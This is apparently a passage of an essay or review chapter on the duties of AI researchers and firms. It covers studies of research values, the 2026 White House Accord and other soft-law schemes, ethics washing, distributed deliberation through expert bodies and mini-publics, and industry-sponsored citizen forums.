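Several studies have counted how often machine-learning papers show any sign of either duty. The best-known early one is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), in which Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Only 15% connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible negative effects. Far more valued performance; *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports a figure of 87% from an earlier version of the study. In her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane argued that even technical values such as accuracy are not politically neutral. The health-care algorithm supports her argument, since its accurate cost predictions did not help the patients it passed over.

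The hundred famous papers in Birhane's study may not be typical, and most of them came out before conferences began asking authors about the effects of their work. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used software to extend Birhane's approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They found that fields such as computer vision still stressed performance, novelty and how widely a method applies.

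The nearest recent equivalent to the 15% is in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025). The study used a language model to extract the main research question from each of about 102,000 AI papers posted online between 2014 and 2024, and a second program to classify whether each question concerned society. The question concerned society in 12% of the papers. The share was 8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and 35% for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars but no natural scientists.

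The two studies counted different things, so the difference between 15% and 12% does not show a decline. Birhane and colleagues could count a paper that mentioned a need in its introduction, even if its main question was purely technical. Markus and colleagues also combined needs with harms, so a paper on medical scans and a paper on biased scans would both count as societal. One of the four subject areas they searched was "Computers and Society", which probably raised their figure. They found no clear trend over the decade.

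*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Research on AI safety, meaning work on dangers such as misuse and loss of control, grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the AI ethics papers. But the models were given only titles and abstracts, and a paper on stopping a model from giving dangerous instructions may be intended to prevent harm without mentioning who would be harmed. The 11% is therefore better evidence of how safety researchers present their work than of whether they care about harm.

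Authors are more forthcoming about risks when asked. EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, requires authors to complete a checklist that includes a question on whether they discussed potential risks. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the 3,214 checklists from the 2025 conference and report that 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work. About one in six of those who answered "no" left the explanation blank. Some who answered "yes" pointed to a passage that covered only technical limitations, so fewer than 47% of authors had discussed a risk to people.

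Some papers may have few risks to discuss. A proof about how fast an algorithm converges, for example, has no obvious way to harm anyone. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), an experimental AI assistant checked authors' answers for 234 papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Many authors had marked the question on risks "not applicable", and the assistant accepted many of those answers. Counts of papers that discuss risks would mean more if they covered only papers whose methods somebody could plausibly use on people.

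*Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) argues that machine-learning papers often claim social benefits but usually support them only with scores on standard tests. One of its examples is facial recognition, which researchers had advertised as convenient and close to human performance, and which led to the false arrest of an American named Robert Williams. Kou and colleagues reject the common defence that scientists' job is to build good models and that they have no training in social questions. They want researchers to answer for the benefits they claim or imply. Even purely theoretical work can rest on an unstated social claim, and they think its authors should spell that claim out. The demand is easiest to justify when researchers have explicitly promised a benefit, because they chose to make that promise. It also has a precedent in a conference on innovative applications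 of AI, which for more than three decades has asked for systems already in use, with measured benefits.

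## The responsibility to govern

Buhmann and Fieseler call governance a meta-responsibility, because it makes the duties to prevent harm and do good easier to fulfil. For example, all drivers have a duty not to run anyone over, and those who campaign for a speed limit make that duty easier for everyone else to fulfil.

AI developers need such institutions partly because they compete with each other. Suppose that thorough testing for bias adds $200,000 to the cost of a medical product, and hospitals can't tell a tested product from an untested one. Most will buy the cheaper product, so a firm that tests will lose sales and may stop testing. If every firm has to publish the results of the same tests, hospitals can compare products on bias as well as price.

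Institutions also help when preventing harm conflicts with doing good, because a firm has no special authority to decide which matters more. Scherer and Voegtlin (2020), in *Corporate Governance for Responsible Innovation*, give the example of tracking people's phones during a pandemic. Tracking may slow the disease, but it threatens privacy, and governments or firms could misuse the data for other purposes. Scherer and Voegtlin argue that such restrictions on rights are justifiable only under legal rules, after a democratic debate about the benefits and harms, and if no less intrusive measure is available.

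### Why traceability comes first

Buhmann and Fieseler give priority in governance to making AI systems and their effects traceable, because people can't correct a harm they haven't noticed. Similarly, a hospital can't sensibly expand a care programme without knowing whether it works.

Governments can sometimes manage a harm without tracing each case to its cause. The United States has a fund for people injured by vaccines, which pays for certain listed injuries if they appear within a set time after the injection, without requiring patients to prove that the vaccine was the cause. A similar fund could compensate people for some harms from AI. But officials needed studies of many patients to decide which vaccine injuries to list, so even this scheme depends on tracing harm across a population. It also does little to prevent further injuries.

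Tracing a harm doesn't always require a full understanding of the system. Obermeyer and colleagues could have found the bias in the health-care software even if nobody had understood its calculations, because they had access to the right records.

Buhmann and Fieseler want people to examine the methods of governance too. Developers already have many checklists, audit procedures and documentation templates for turning ethical principles into practice. Developers who choose among these themselves may pick the most convenient, and many of the methods test a system only once, even though it will keep changing. Jessica Morley and colleagues, whose 2021 work Buhmann and Fieseler cite, found little evidence that such methods had made AI systems easier to govern. They warned that the methods could even do harm by giving people a false sense of security.

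### The three tasks in the health-care case

The manufacturer of the health-care software could have done some of the work in the grid's governance column by itself, but most of it required hospitals, regulators or competitors to take part.

To keep out weak evidence, hospitals could have agreed to buy only from suppliers who stated exactly what their software predicted and showed that the prediction matched medical need in every large group of patients. The supplier would then have had to justify using cost as a measure of need before making a sale. An institution can make weak evidence look credible if it checks the wrong thing, as the Society of Actuaries did.

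Monitoring would have had to continue after the sale. A single hospital may have too few patients near the threshold to distinguish bias from chance, and the manufacturer may have scores from many hospitals but not the medical records to compare them with. A shared register could combine the scores with the records. Britain's Yellow Card scheme is a precedent from medicine. It began in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Doctors report suspected side effects to a national body, which can notice patterns too rare for any one doctor to see. A nurse who suspected that the software was passing over sick patients had no comparable place to report it.

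To scrutinize the software, outsiders need access to its scores, and someone must record each version and who decided what it should predict. Without these records, a patient who complains a year later may be unable to find out which version scored her. In October 2019, as soon as the study by Obermeyer and colleagues appeared, New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the parent company of the software's seller, and demanded that it deal with the bias. They could do so because a few researchers had obtained unusual access to the scores. Under the responsibility to govern, developers would help make such access routine.

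### From gaps in the law to a public role for firms

In the central argument for political corporate social responsibility, Scherer and Voegtlin claim that companies can no longer leave the public interest to the state. On the traditional view, which the economist Milton Friedman defended in 1970, governments make the rules and companies pursue profit within them. Scherer and Voegtlin reply that this division of labour works only if governments are able and willing to regulate companies or make them pay for the damage they do. They think governments now fail at this too often for companies to rely on them, particularly when production moves to countries with weak institutions. Companies that take on public tasks in these circumstances become public actors, and Scherer and Voegtlin conclude that they should be subject to democratic control.

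The law on AI has gaps. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 (Buddeberg, 2026, *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*). Even a rule written to prevent discrimination by software can miss some of it. In 2024 the US health department required hospitals that receive federal money to look for decision tools whose inputs measure characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The health-care software did not use race, so a hospital looking for such tools would have had little reason to check it for racial bias, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

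Buhmann and Fieseler think political corporate social responsibility suits AI especially well. A firm may obey every law and still be unable to explain its system to people who object to it, so compliance alone will not earn their trust. The firm also needs to know about effects that are visible only to the people who use the system or live with its decisions, so it has a practical reason to talk to them as well as an ethical one.

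The argument is weakest where it moves from a gap in the law to a public role for firms, since the gap might only be a reason for better laws. This objection is particularly appealing for AI because the governments concerned are not fragile, and the EU and the US could pass more laws if they chose to. Some companies and their investors also work to keep the gaps open. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. For such firms, the responsibility to govern might begin with not obstructing legislation.

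### Two soft-law schemes

Voegtlin and Scherer hoped that voluntary rules, or soft law, would fill some of the gaps. The record of two large schemes suggests that how well such rules work depends heavily on whether anyone checks compliance.

The United Nations Global Compact, which began in 2000, is the looser of the two. Companies endorse ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and publish a yearly progress report. The UN removes companies that don't report but doesn't verify the reports. In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared members with non-members among about 3,000 American companies between 2000 and 2010. Members improved on superficial measures but did worse than non-members on the more costly and fundamental ones. Scherer and Voegtlin concede that companies' contributions to sustainable development are "often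 more symbolic than substantial".

The Forest Stewardship Council is stricter. Certifiers inspect the forests, and an owner who breaks the rules can lose the label. Robert Heilmayr and Eric Lambin (2016) studied three private schemes in Chile, including the Council's, that were meant to stop owners from replacing natural forest with plantations. Participation reduced the loss of natural forest by between 2% and 23% compared with similar properties outside the schemes. But Allen Blackman and colleagues (2018) could not detect any effect of the Council's certification on deforestation in Mexico. One possible reason is that owners who already look after their forests are the most likely to apply, which leaves little for certification to change.

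The Council's scheme has another weakness relevant to AI. The forest owner chooses and pays the certifier, who may worry about losing a customer. The Council limits the damage by having certifiers apply a standard that environmental and social groups helped set.

### Power without a mandate

Even an effective scheme may give companies power that nobody voted to give them. In *Accountable to Whom?* (2018), the philosophers Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty distinguish supervising authorities, who hold others to account, from functionaries, who have to answer to them. For example, a town council that decides which roads to repair is a supervising authority, and the contractor who repairs them is a functionary. The contractor may know far more about asphalt, and the council should consider his advice, but he doesn't get a vote on the budget.

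Hussain and Moriarty argue that political corporate social responsibility, which was supposed to make powerful companies answer to the public, instead makes them authorities who judge other people's demands. They would exclude companies from policymaking altogether and leave it to organisations that meet certain standards for representing citizens. By their reasoning, even the third of the votes that business interests hold in the Forest Stewardship Council would be too much.

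Buhmann and Fieseler take the danger seriously. They want developers to have an active role in technical discussions among experts, but would keep the industry out of citizens' panels wherever possible. They also argue that an industry with no political involvement may be a much greater threat to responsible innovation, because laws and fixed rules alone cannot deal with opaque systems.

If outsiders can't understand a system without its developers, that is a good reason to make the developers explain it, but not to let them share in the decision. Drug companies give regulators their trial data, but they don't get a vote on whether to approve the drug. Limiting the industry to technical questions helps only if those questions are purely technical. Engineers who set an acceptable error rate for medical software, for example, are partly deciding how much risk patients should bear.

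### Ethics washing and the reply to it

Other critics doubt that companies want to govern at all. They accuse the AI industry of ethics washing, which means adopting ethical language and procedures mainly to protect its reputation or delay regulation. Buhmann and Fieseler acknowledge a related worry from the business literature, that a company may find it easier to discuss a disputed practice than to stop it.

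They answer that joining for show may be a first step towards something better. They cite Patrick Haack, Dirk Martignoni and Dennis Schoeneborn, whose *A Bait-and-Switch Model of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2020) offers a theory of how this could happen. In this theory, nobody checks very closely at first, so joining a scheme is easy and many companies do. Later, closer scrutiny makes pretending harder, and companies that have publicly committed themselves find it awkward to leave, so some start doing what they had claimed to do.

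The theory is plausible, but it only works if companies are actually scrutinized. In the Global Compact they mostly weren't, and ten years of membership did little to change their more fundamental conduct. Buhmann and Fieseler suggest that the opacity of AI systems may put some pressure on companies. A company that can't predict how its own system will fail has a reason to want early warnings from outsiders. However, this doesn't give a company that is hiding a known problem any reason to be open.

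In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored sixteen AI companies on how well they had kept eight commitments dating from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting the files that contain a trained model was only 17%. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores suggest.

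Several leading companies had voluntarily started publishing frameworks for managing severe risks, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to publish one. Buhmann and Fieseler hope that voluntary practices will become firmer in this way, although it took legislators to make this one compulsory.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI. The companies promised to control and monitor their models, give oversight staff enough authority to keep the models from breaking into computer systems, accept outside assessment and have a board committee review their progress.

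President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Buhmann and Fieseler's reply also depends on the expectation that companies will do more.

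The original accord had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House published five, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is softer. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance.

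Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, so these promises are easier to check than a general promise to be responsible. But Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could apparently meet every deadline while limiting what its auditor examines and keeping the findings private. Wheeler's objection is therefore stronger against the accord than against the Forest Stewardship Council, whose certifiers work to a standard that the forest owners did not write alone.

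The accord also covers only part of the responsibility to govern. The published controls concentrate on models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways. They would not have caught the fault in the health-care software, which measured need unfairly. Shortly before the signing, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

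Hussain and Moriarty's objection also applies, because the chief executives helped decide their own duties. They negotiated with an elected president, which gives the accord more of a mandate than a purely private scheme, but the people whom AI affects had no comparable role. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse and the president opposes federal legislation. The accord may reduce the pressure for a law, as critics of ethics washing would expect, but the delay began before the accord, so it is hard to blame the accord for it.

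For now, the accord gives Buhmann and Fieseler's reply little support. Better evidence would be an auditor publishing a finding that a company disliked, and the company then changing its models or plans.

### Firms or researchers

Buhmann and Fieseler's 2022 article is about the AI industry's duties, whereas Wong applies the three responsibilities to individual researchers. This change matters most for governance, because a doctoral student can check data for bias and choose a useful problem but can't set up a national register or hire an auditor. If people have only the duties they can fulfil, the student may seem to have no responsibility to govern.

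Buddeberg's account of shared responsibility offers a way to avoid this conclusion. She draws on the American philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about sweatshops. No single shopper, factory manager or official causes the conditions there, but all of them take part in the system that produces those conditions. Young thought that legal liability was too narrow for such cases, because each person can plead ignorance, an employer's orders or powerlessness against the market. AI researchers can make the same excuses. Young held that everyone who takes part in an unjust system should work with others to change it, and that what they should do, and how much, depends on their position and power.

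Buddeberg combines this with the work of Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher who held that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems, raising them publicly and making sure someone is assigned to solve them. She mentions the European Union's AI Office as one institution that now has such a job. A student who can't audit the industry can still notice that nobody is auditing a particular kind of system, and tell people who could audit it.

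Buddeberg writes more about citizens, users and workers than about researchers. Using *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, she describes workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for AI systems, often on very short contracts and for pay at or below subsistence level. The grid easily misses these workers because it is mainly about what a system does once it exists and includes little about how its makers treat the people who prepare its data. Buddeberg thinks that even these workers share responsibility for changing their conditions, because they know those conditions best, but that they need help from people with more power. Researchers who buy labelled data can ask about pay and contracts.

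Shared responsibility is easy to evade. In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to Young's reluctance to blame people for past failures. She argued that someone who has a duty to help change a system and does nothing for years is at fault. This suggests tying researchers' duty to specific tasks, so that others can tell whether they have done them.

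Researchers can do some of these tasks without any power over a firm. They can write down what their model predicts, whom they tested it on and where it fails, so that auditors have a record to work from years later. Before they accept a company's data or money, they can ask for the right to publish unwelcome results and to let outsiders repeat the tests. They can also join the committees that write technical standards, or give evidence to legislators who otherwise hear mostly from companies. A professor with a permanent job can do more of this than a student who needs a reference from the company, and so has less excuse not to.

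Researchers inside companies know more about their employers' AI systems than outsiders do, but they take a greater risk by raising concerns. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models, and that these concerns went unheeded for months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. California's 2025 law protects some employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic dangers, but it mainly covers those whose job is to manage such risks. It doesn't require anyone to act on their warnings.

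Researchers who act as a group are harder to ignore than those who act alone. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which helped the American military analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The employees had changed company policy without any formal power, but they had no institution to hold Google to it. Buddeberg doubts that collective action will soon succeed against such powerful companies, though she thinks the duty to try does not depend mainly on the chance of success.

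Obermeyer and several colleagues later wrote the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide for hospitals, insurers and regulators. It recommends that an organisation list all the algorithms it uses, put a named person in charge of them, and check whether each one predicts what it is supposed to. The researchers could not make any hospital follow the guide, but it gave hospitals that wanted to check their software a method for doing so.

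## How the deliberation is meant to work

Buhmann and Fieseler want deliberation to guide the institutions that govern AI, and they set three standards for it: participation, comprehension and multivocality. The standards come from political scientists looking for ways to assess the quality of debate in parliaments and international bodies. All three are hard to meet when the subject is an AI system.

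Suppose a city plans to buy software that predicts which tenants will lose their homes within six months, so that its housing advisers can visit them first.

### Three standards and what obstructs them

Participation means that everyone a system might harm has equal access to the discussions in which people raise problems and argue about solutions. In the city, this includes tenants as well as people who rent a room without a contract, whom the software may never score. One public meeting would not be enough, because updates and new data will later change the software people discussed there. Buhmann and Fieseler also complain that proposals for involving outsiders tend to treat "the public" as a single body, without saying who should discuss what with whom.

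Comprehension means that participants have all the necessary information about the problem and the proposed solutions, including their possible consequences. Opacity directly hinders this. Developers can reduce expert opacity by replacing a complicated model with one that people can follow, but with true opacity, nobody has the information that participants need.

Experts also have gaps in their knowledge that only citizens can fill. An engineer may know how the software weighs a missed rent payment but not know that tenants on one street are withholding rent because the heating is broken.

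Multivocality means that participants can voice their concerns, exchange arguments freely and change their minds when they hear a better one. Public code repositories, where developers post their programs for anyone to read, partly meet the other two standards because anybody can enter and information is plentiful, but they can fail this one because experts dominate the discussion. Journalists can speak up for people who go unheard there, but only when the story is big enough to interest them, and a story about a dozen wrongly ranked tenants in one city probably wouldn't be.

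The standards also conflict when participants have unequal knowledge. If the city opens its discussion of the software to everyone, most participants will struggle with the statistics, but admitting only people who understand the statistics would exclude nearly all the tenants.

### Dividing the work between three venues

Buhmann and Fieseler conclude that no single forum can meet all three standards. They propose what they call distributed deliberation, in which several venues each do part of the work and pass their results to the others. In the abstract published by NTNU, they describe the task as "situating" the AI industry's knowledge within a deliberative system.

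Much of the model comes from the political theorist Alfred Moore. In *Deliberative elitism?* (2016), he asks how a democracy, whose citizens are supposed to be equals, can give authority to experts. He treats this as one case of the more general problem of how different discussions should relate to each other and to the public watching them. Buhmann and Fieseler take two conditions from his work. The experts' authority is legitimate only if people outside the expert body have a real chance to contest its conclusions and withdraw their support. Outsiders must also be able to influence what the experts discuss, because otherwise the experts will miss problems that only users can see.

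| Venue | Who takes part | Main stages | What it passes on | The AI industry's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert bodies | Specialists, including developers, chosen for their competence | Design and development | Assessments of systems; proposed tools and policies | Active and structured |
| The wider public | Citizens, users, journalists, social movements | Testing, deployment and monitoring | Moral judgments, reports of new problems, resistance | No fixed role |
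| Mini-publics | A small sample of citizens | All stages | Explanations for the public; stories for the press; views on how to divide the work | Excluded wherever possible |

Expert bodies are committees, commissions and councils that deal with fairly narrow technical questions, such as how much less reliable a cheaper system is, or which data a model was trained on. Experts mostly discuss how a system works among themselves, but they owe outsiders an explanation of why it made a particular decision. They work mainly in the early stages because more of the problems there have technical answers, whereas effects that appear after years of use call for judgments about the public good. Expert bodies do badly on participation but well on the other two standards, since people with similar knowledge can argue more or less as equals.

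Buhmann and Fieseler admit that AI ethics councils don't fit this description. Their members are experts, but the questions they discuss are moral ones.

The wider public judges norms. Buhmann and Fieseler regard ordinary users as potential "citizen experts" because users know from experience what a system does in a particular place. The public examines the experts' conclusions from the standpoint of everyday life, tells the experts about problems that have emerged in use, and resists systems and policies it finds unacceptable. Most of this happens once people are using a system, but the public also has a say earlier, for example about which personal characteristics a model should never take into account.

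Mini-publics translate between the other two, putting technical findings into plain language and connecting people's moral concerns to particular choices about data or code. They can also draw journalists' attention to problems that would otherwise stay hidden. Their least obvious job is what Moore calls metadeliberation, or discussion about the division of labour itself. They ask whether questions that the experts have kept for themselves are really technical, which the experts are badly placed to ask.

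### Asking the dissenters

Outsiders usually can't follow a technical argument, and they can't tell whether the experts argued fairly because they were not in the room. Buhmann and Fieseler report that Moore proposes having the experts vote. A decision needs a majority, and the members who voted against it must also publicly confirm that the others took proper account of their criticisms and that they had ample opportunity to prevent the decision.

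If seven out of nine experts approve a test for bias, a layperson learns only that most of them liked it. The two who lost have reason to complain about the procedure, so if even they say they got a fair hearing, the layperson has better grounds for accepting the result. The two can say this and still disagree with the decision. Moore calls this deliberative acceptance.

The signal can mislead, because dissenters who hope for a seat on the next panel may confirm more than they believe, and a panel of like-minded people will have no dissenters to ask. Passing Moore's test is also evidence only that the procedure was sound, not that the conclusion was right. The actuaries who judged health-care software by how well it predicted cost might easily have passed, because perhaps none of them thought to object.

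### The city's software, from proposal to use

The city's proposal would go first to an expert panel, which might include two of the supplier's engineers, a statistician and a housing researcher. They discover that the software learned from court records, although many landlords force tenants out without going to court. Seven of the nine members recommend going ahead if the supplier adds data from homeless shelters. The other two think the data would still be too poor, but confirm that the panel considered their objection. The panel publishes both the objection and this confirmation.

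A mini-public of twenty-four residents, chosen by lottery, then questions the majority and the dissenters. Nobody who works for the supplier can be a member. The residents write a two-page summary explaining that people who rent without a contract will rarely get a visit. They also notice that the experts have settled how many needless visits the city should accept for each eviction it prevents. The residents think this is a question about how to use public money, and ask for a public debate.

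In that debate, some tenants welcome the idea of a visit, while others fear their landlord will hear about it. A tenants' union demands that the city never share the scores and that it let anyone refuse to be scored. The mini-public works out what this would mean in practice and sends its answer back to the experts, who write an opt-out and separate storage for the scores into the contract. The supplier's engineers can say what this will cost, but they have no vote in the mini-public on whether it is worth it.

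A year after the launch, tenants report that some landlords have started to threaten court action earlier, because tenants with high scores get an adviser who may arrange for the city to pay the overdue rent. Tests of the software had not revealed this, and the experts had no reason to look for a fault because its predictions were accurate. The tenants' union takes these reports to the mini-public, which collects similar cases and gives them to a local newspaper. The experts then reopen their assessment.

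Each venue passes on an assessment, an explanation or a complaint, but the model gives none of them the power to switch the software off. In this case the city council could do so. If a private company were using the software, the company would decide unless a regulator stepped in. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) offers a later deliberative framework for policymakers that does provide for such a decision. It has a coordinative space, where policymakers set the rules and procedures; a communicative space, where people debate what is at stake; and a decision space, where someone makes the final decision and answers for the result. Buhmann and Fieseler describe the first two in far more detail than the third.

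### Could mini-publics displace the public?

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, is the best-known critic of mini-publics among supporters of deliberative democracy. In 2015 she argued that if governments generally used mini-publics to shape policy, the political system as a whole would become less legitimate. *Lafont* (2020), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, quotes the abstract.

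Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues against letting mini-publics make binding decisions. Their supporters say that deliberation acts as a filter, turning hasty opinions into considered ones, and that random selection makes the group a mirror of the population. Lafont replies that the filtering makes the group less representative. On the first morning, the city's twenty-four residents may think much as their neighbours do. After several weekends of evidence they know far more, and some have changed their minds, which was the purpose of bringing them together. They now resemble experts more than they resemble the neighbours they would be deciding for.

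If supporters defend mini-publics purely for the quality of their decisions, and no longer for mirroring the population, Lafont asks why they shouldn't choose members with more expertise or include some foreigners. And if informed judgment is all that matters, it becomes hard to explain why uninformed people should vote in elections.

She also argues that because members of a mini-public usually remain divided at the end, a citizen who did not take part can't assume that she would have ended up in the majority. Someone who trusts Oxfam on poverty cannot also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. The citizen would need to know which side the majority had taken before deciding whether to trust it, and by then she would be relying on her own judgment.

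Buhmann and Fieseler discuss Lafont's 2015 objection and reply that mini-publics can supplement the public's judgment without replacing it. This reply fits their model, in which mini-publics explain and publicise but do not decide. Lafont approves of some uses like this. For example, if a representative group comes round to an unpopular minority's view after hearing the evidence, the minority can use the result to make everyone else reconsider the question. She thinks the result should reopen public debate, not settle it. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, her later replies to critics, she again defends such participatory uses over giving mini-publics power.

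The reply is weaker on whether this would happen in practice. Busy people might accept a mini-public's two-page summary without thinking further, and a small group would then be forming their opinions for them, even without any formal power. Buhmann and Fieseler recognise this danger and call for research on how often it occurs.

Buhmann and Fieseler also weaken their proposal by defining mini-publics loosely. They describe a mini-public as a sample of citizens, but they include think tanks and interest groups, and suggest that forums run by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers or the Royal Society could serve as one. Such bodies don't mirror the population even before deliberation begins. Interest groups are also partisan almost by definition, and Buhmann and Fieseler want to keep partisans out. Lafont's case for the useful kind of mini-public rests on random selection,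 which gives marginalised people a voice and makes the group harder for organised interests to capture. The three-part framework would be easier to defend if it required random selection.

Some theorists want to give mini-publics more power. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. She thinks it could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Lafont's objection would apply much more strongly to an assembly with that much influence than to Buhmann and Fieseler's mini-publics, since billions of people would have to live with conclusions they had no part in reaching. Landemore could answer that they already live with decisions made by a few companies, which neither represent the public nor refine its opinions through deliberation.

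### People who cannot speak

Deliberation depends on people who can argue, which leaves out infants, animals, the environment and future generations. Buhmann and Fieseler accept this limitation, and add that AI might one day have a stake in the outcome too. They refer to earlier work on how a deliberative body could represent those who cannot take part, but offer no solution of their own.

One approach is to appoint somebody to speak for future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but cannot overrule them. A mini-public on AI could give one member a similar role and instruct that member to ask how each proposal would affect people who enter the job market thirty years from now.

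A spokesperson for future people would at least raise the question of their interests. But future people cannot choose their spokesperson or object to what the spokesperson says, so two people could claim to represent them and recommend opposite policies. One might want to slow automation down to protect future people's jobs, and the other to speed it up to make them richer. Future people are probably safer if the deliberation avoids decisions that are hard to reverse, because they can then correct mistakes made on their behalf.

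### Talking instead of changing

This model also raises the worry that companies will discuss a disputed practice instead of stopping it. Buhmann and Fieseler also cite the criticism that company-led negotiations can further silence people who already have little influence. Besides their general reply to the charge of ethics washing, the structure of their model provides an answer. Companies have a large role only in the expert bodies, and the public remains free to reject what those bodies produce.

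That protects the discussion from companies, but it does not make companies act on it. Enough real deliberations have now taken place to examine whether companies act on them.

### Forums run by AI companies

In November 2025, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) held a forum on glasses with a built-in AI assistant, a product Meta sells. The 319 participants were a representative sample of the American population. They took part in a Deliberative Poll, a method in which people answer a survey, study balanced briefing materials, discuss proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. A control group only answered the two surveys.

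The design partly meets all three of Buhmann and Fieseler's standards. Sampling gave people without an organisation behind them a chance to participate. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and 56.5% of participants also used a chatbot that answered questions from those materials. The groups met by video, where an AI moderator managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened if anyone was rude.

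The share of participants who opposed glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support fell by only 2.2 percentage points, so most of the change came from people who had been undecided or had given no opinion. Deliberation here seems to have helped people form a view more often than it reversed one. Support for leaving the user in control of recording rose from 72.5% to 85.5%, and support for letting schools and workplaces set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%.

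The forum was only advisory. Meta also helped to organise it, whereas Buhmann and Fieseler would keep the industry out of a mini-public wherever possible. The choice of proposals matters because participants can rank the options they are given but may never get to consider the one they would have preferred. The three proposals about recording, for instance, all assumed that people would be wearing the glasses.

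Meta took part in a second forum the same month, with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. It covered AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a representative sample of 503 people from the United States and India. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks, but were cautious about complicated medical and financial ones unless the user had safeguards such as final approval. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they wanted agents to ask about users' cultural preferences rather than guess them from location or language.

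A company could turn these sensible requests into product requirements, but neither Meta's account nor Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* mentions a product that changed as a result. The lab's account quotes Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, as saying that the results underscored the importance of the company's existing "key focus areas". That conclusion is convenient for Cohere, though it may be true. A forum that asked for something its sponsors did not want to do would be a harder test.

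In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that any democratic system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The two forums were fairly representative of the countries they covered, and Stanford's detailed figures make the results on glasses transparent. The forums lack accountability, because a company that ignored the results would not have to explain why to anyone.

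Anthropic went a little further in an earlier experiment, which Tech Policy Press' *Let the public govern AI* describes. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to have about 1,000 people draft a constitution for an AI model, meaning a list of principles that the company uses in training. The participants were American adults, selected to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and region. They proposed principles online and voted on each other's proposals. Their list put more emphasis than Anthropic's own on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

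Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's principles. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to their constitution. So a developer did change a commercial product after consulting the public, but only by adding one principle that few people would have opposed. Anthropic was free to choose which principles to adopt. The exercise also involved little deliberation. Participants could vote on a statement but did not discuss it with the person who wrote it, so they had little opportunity to hear reasons or change their minds.

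### California's consultation

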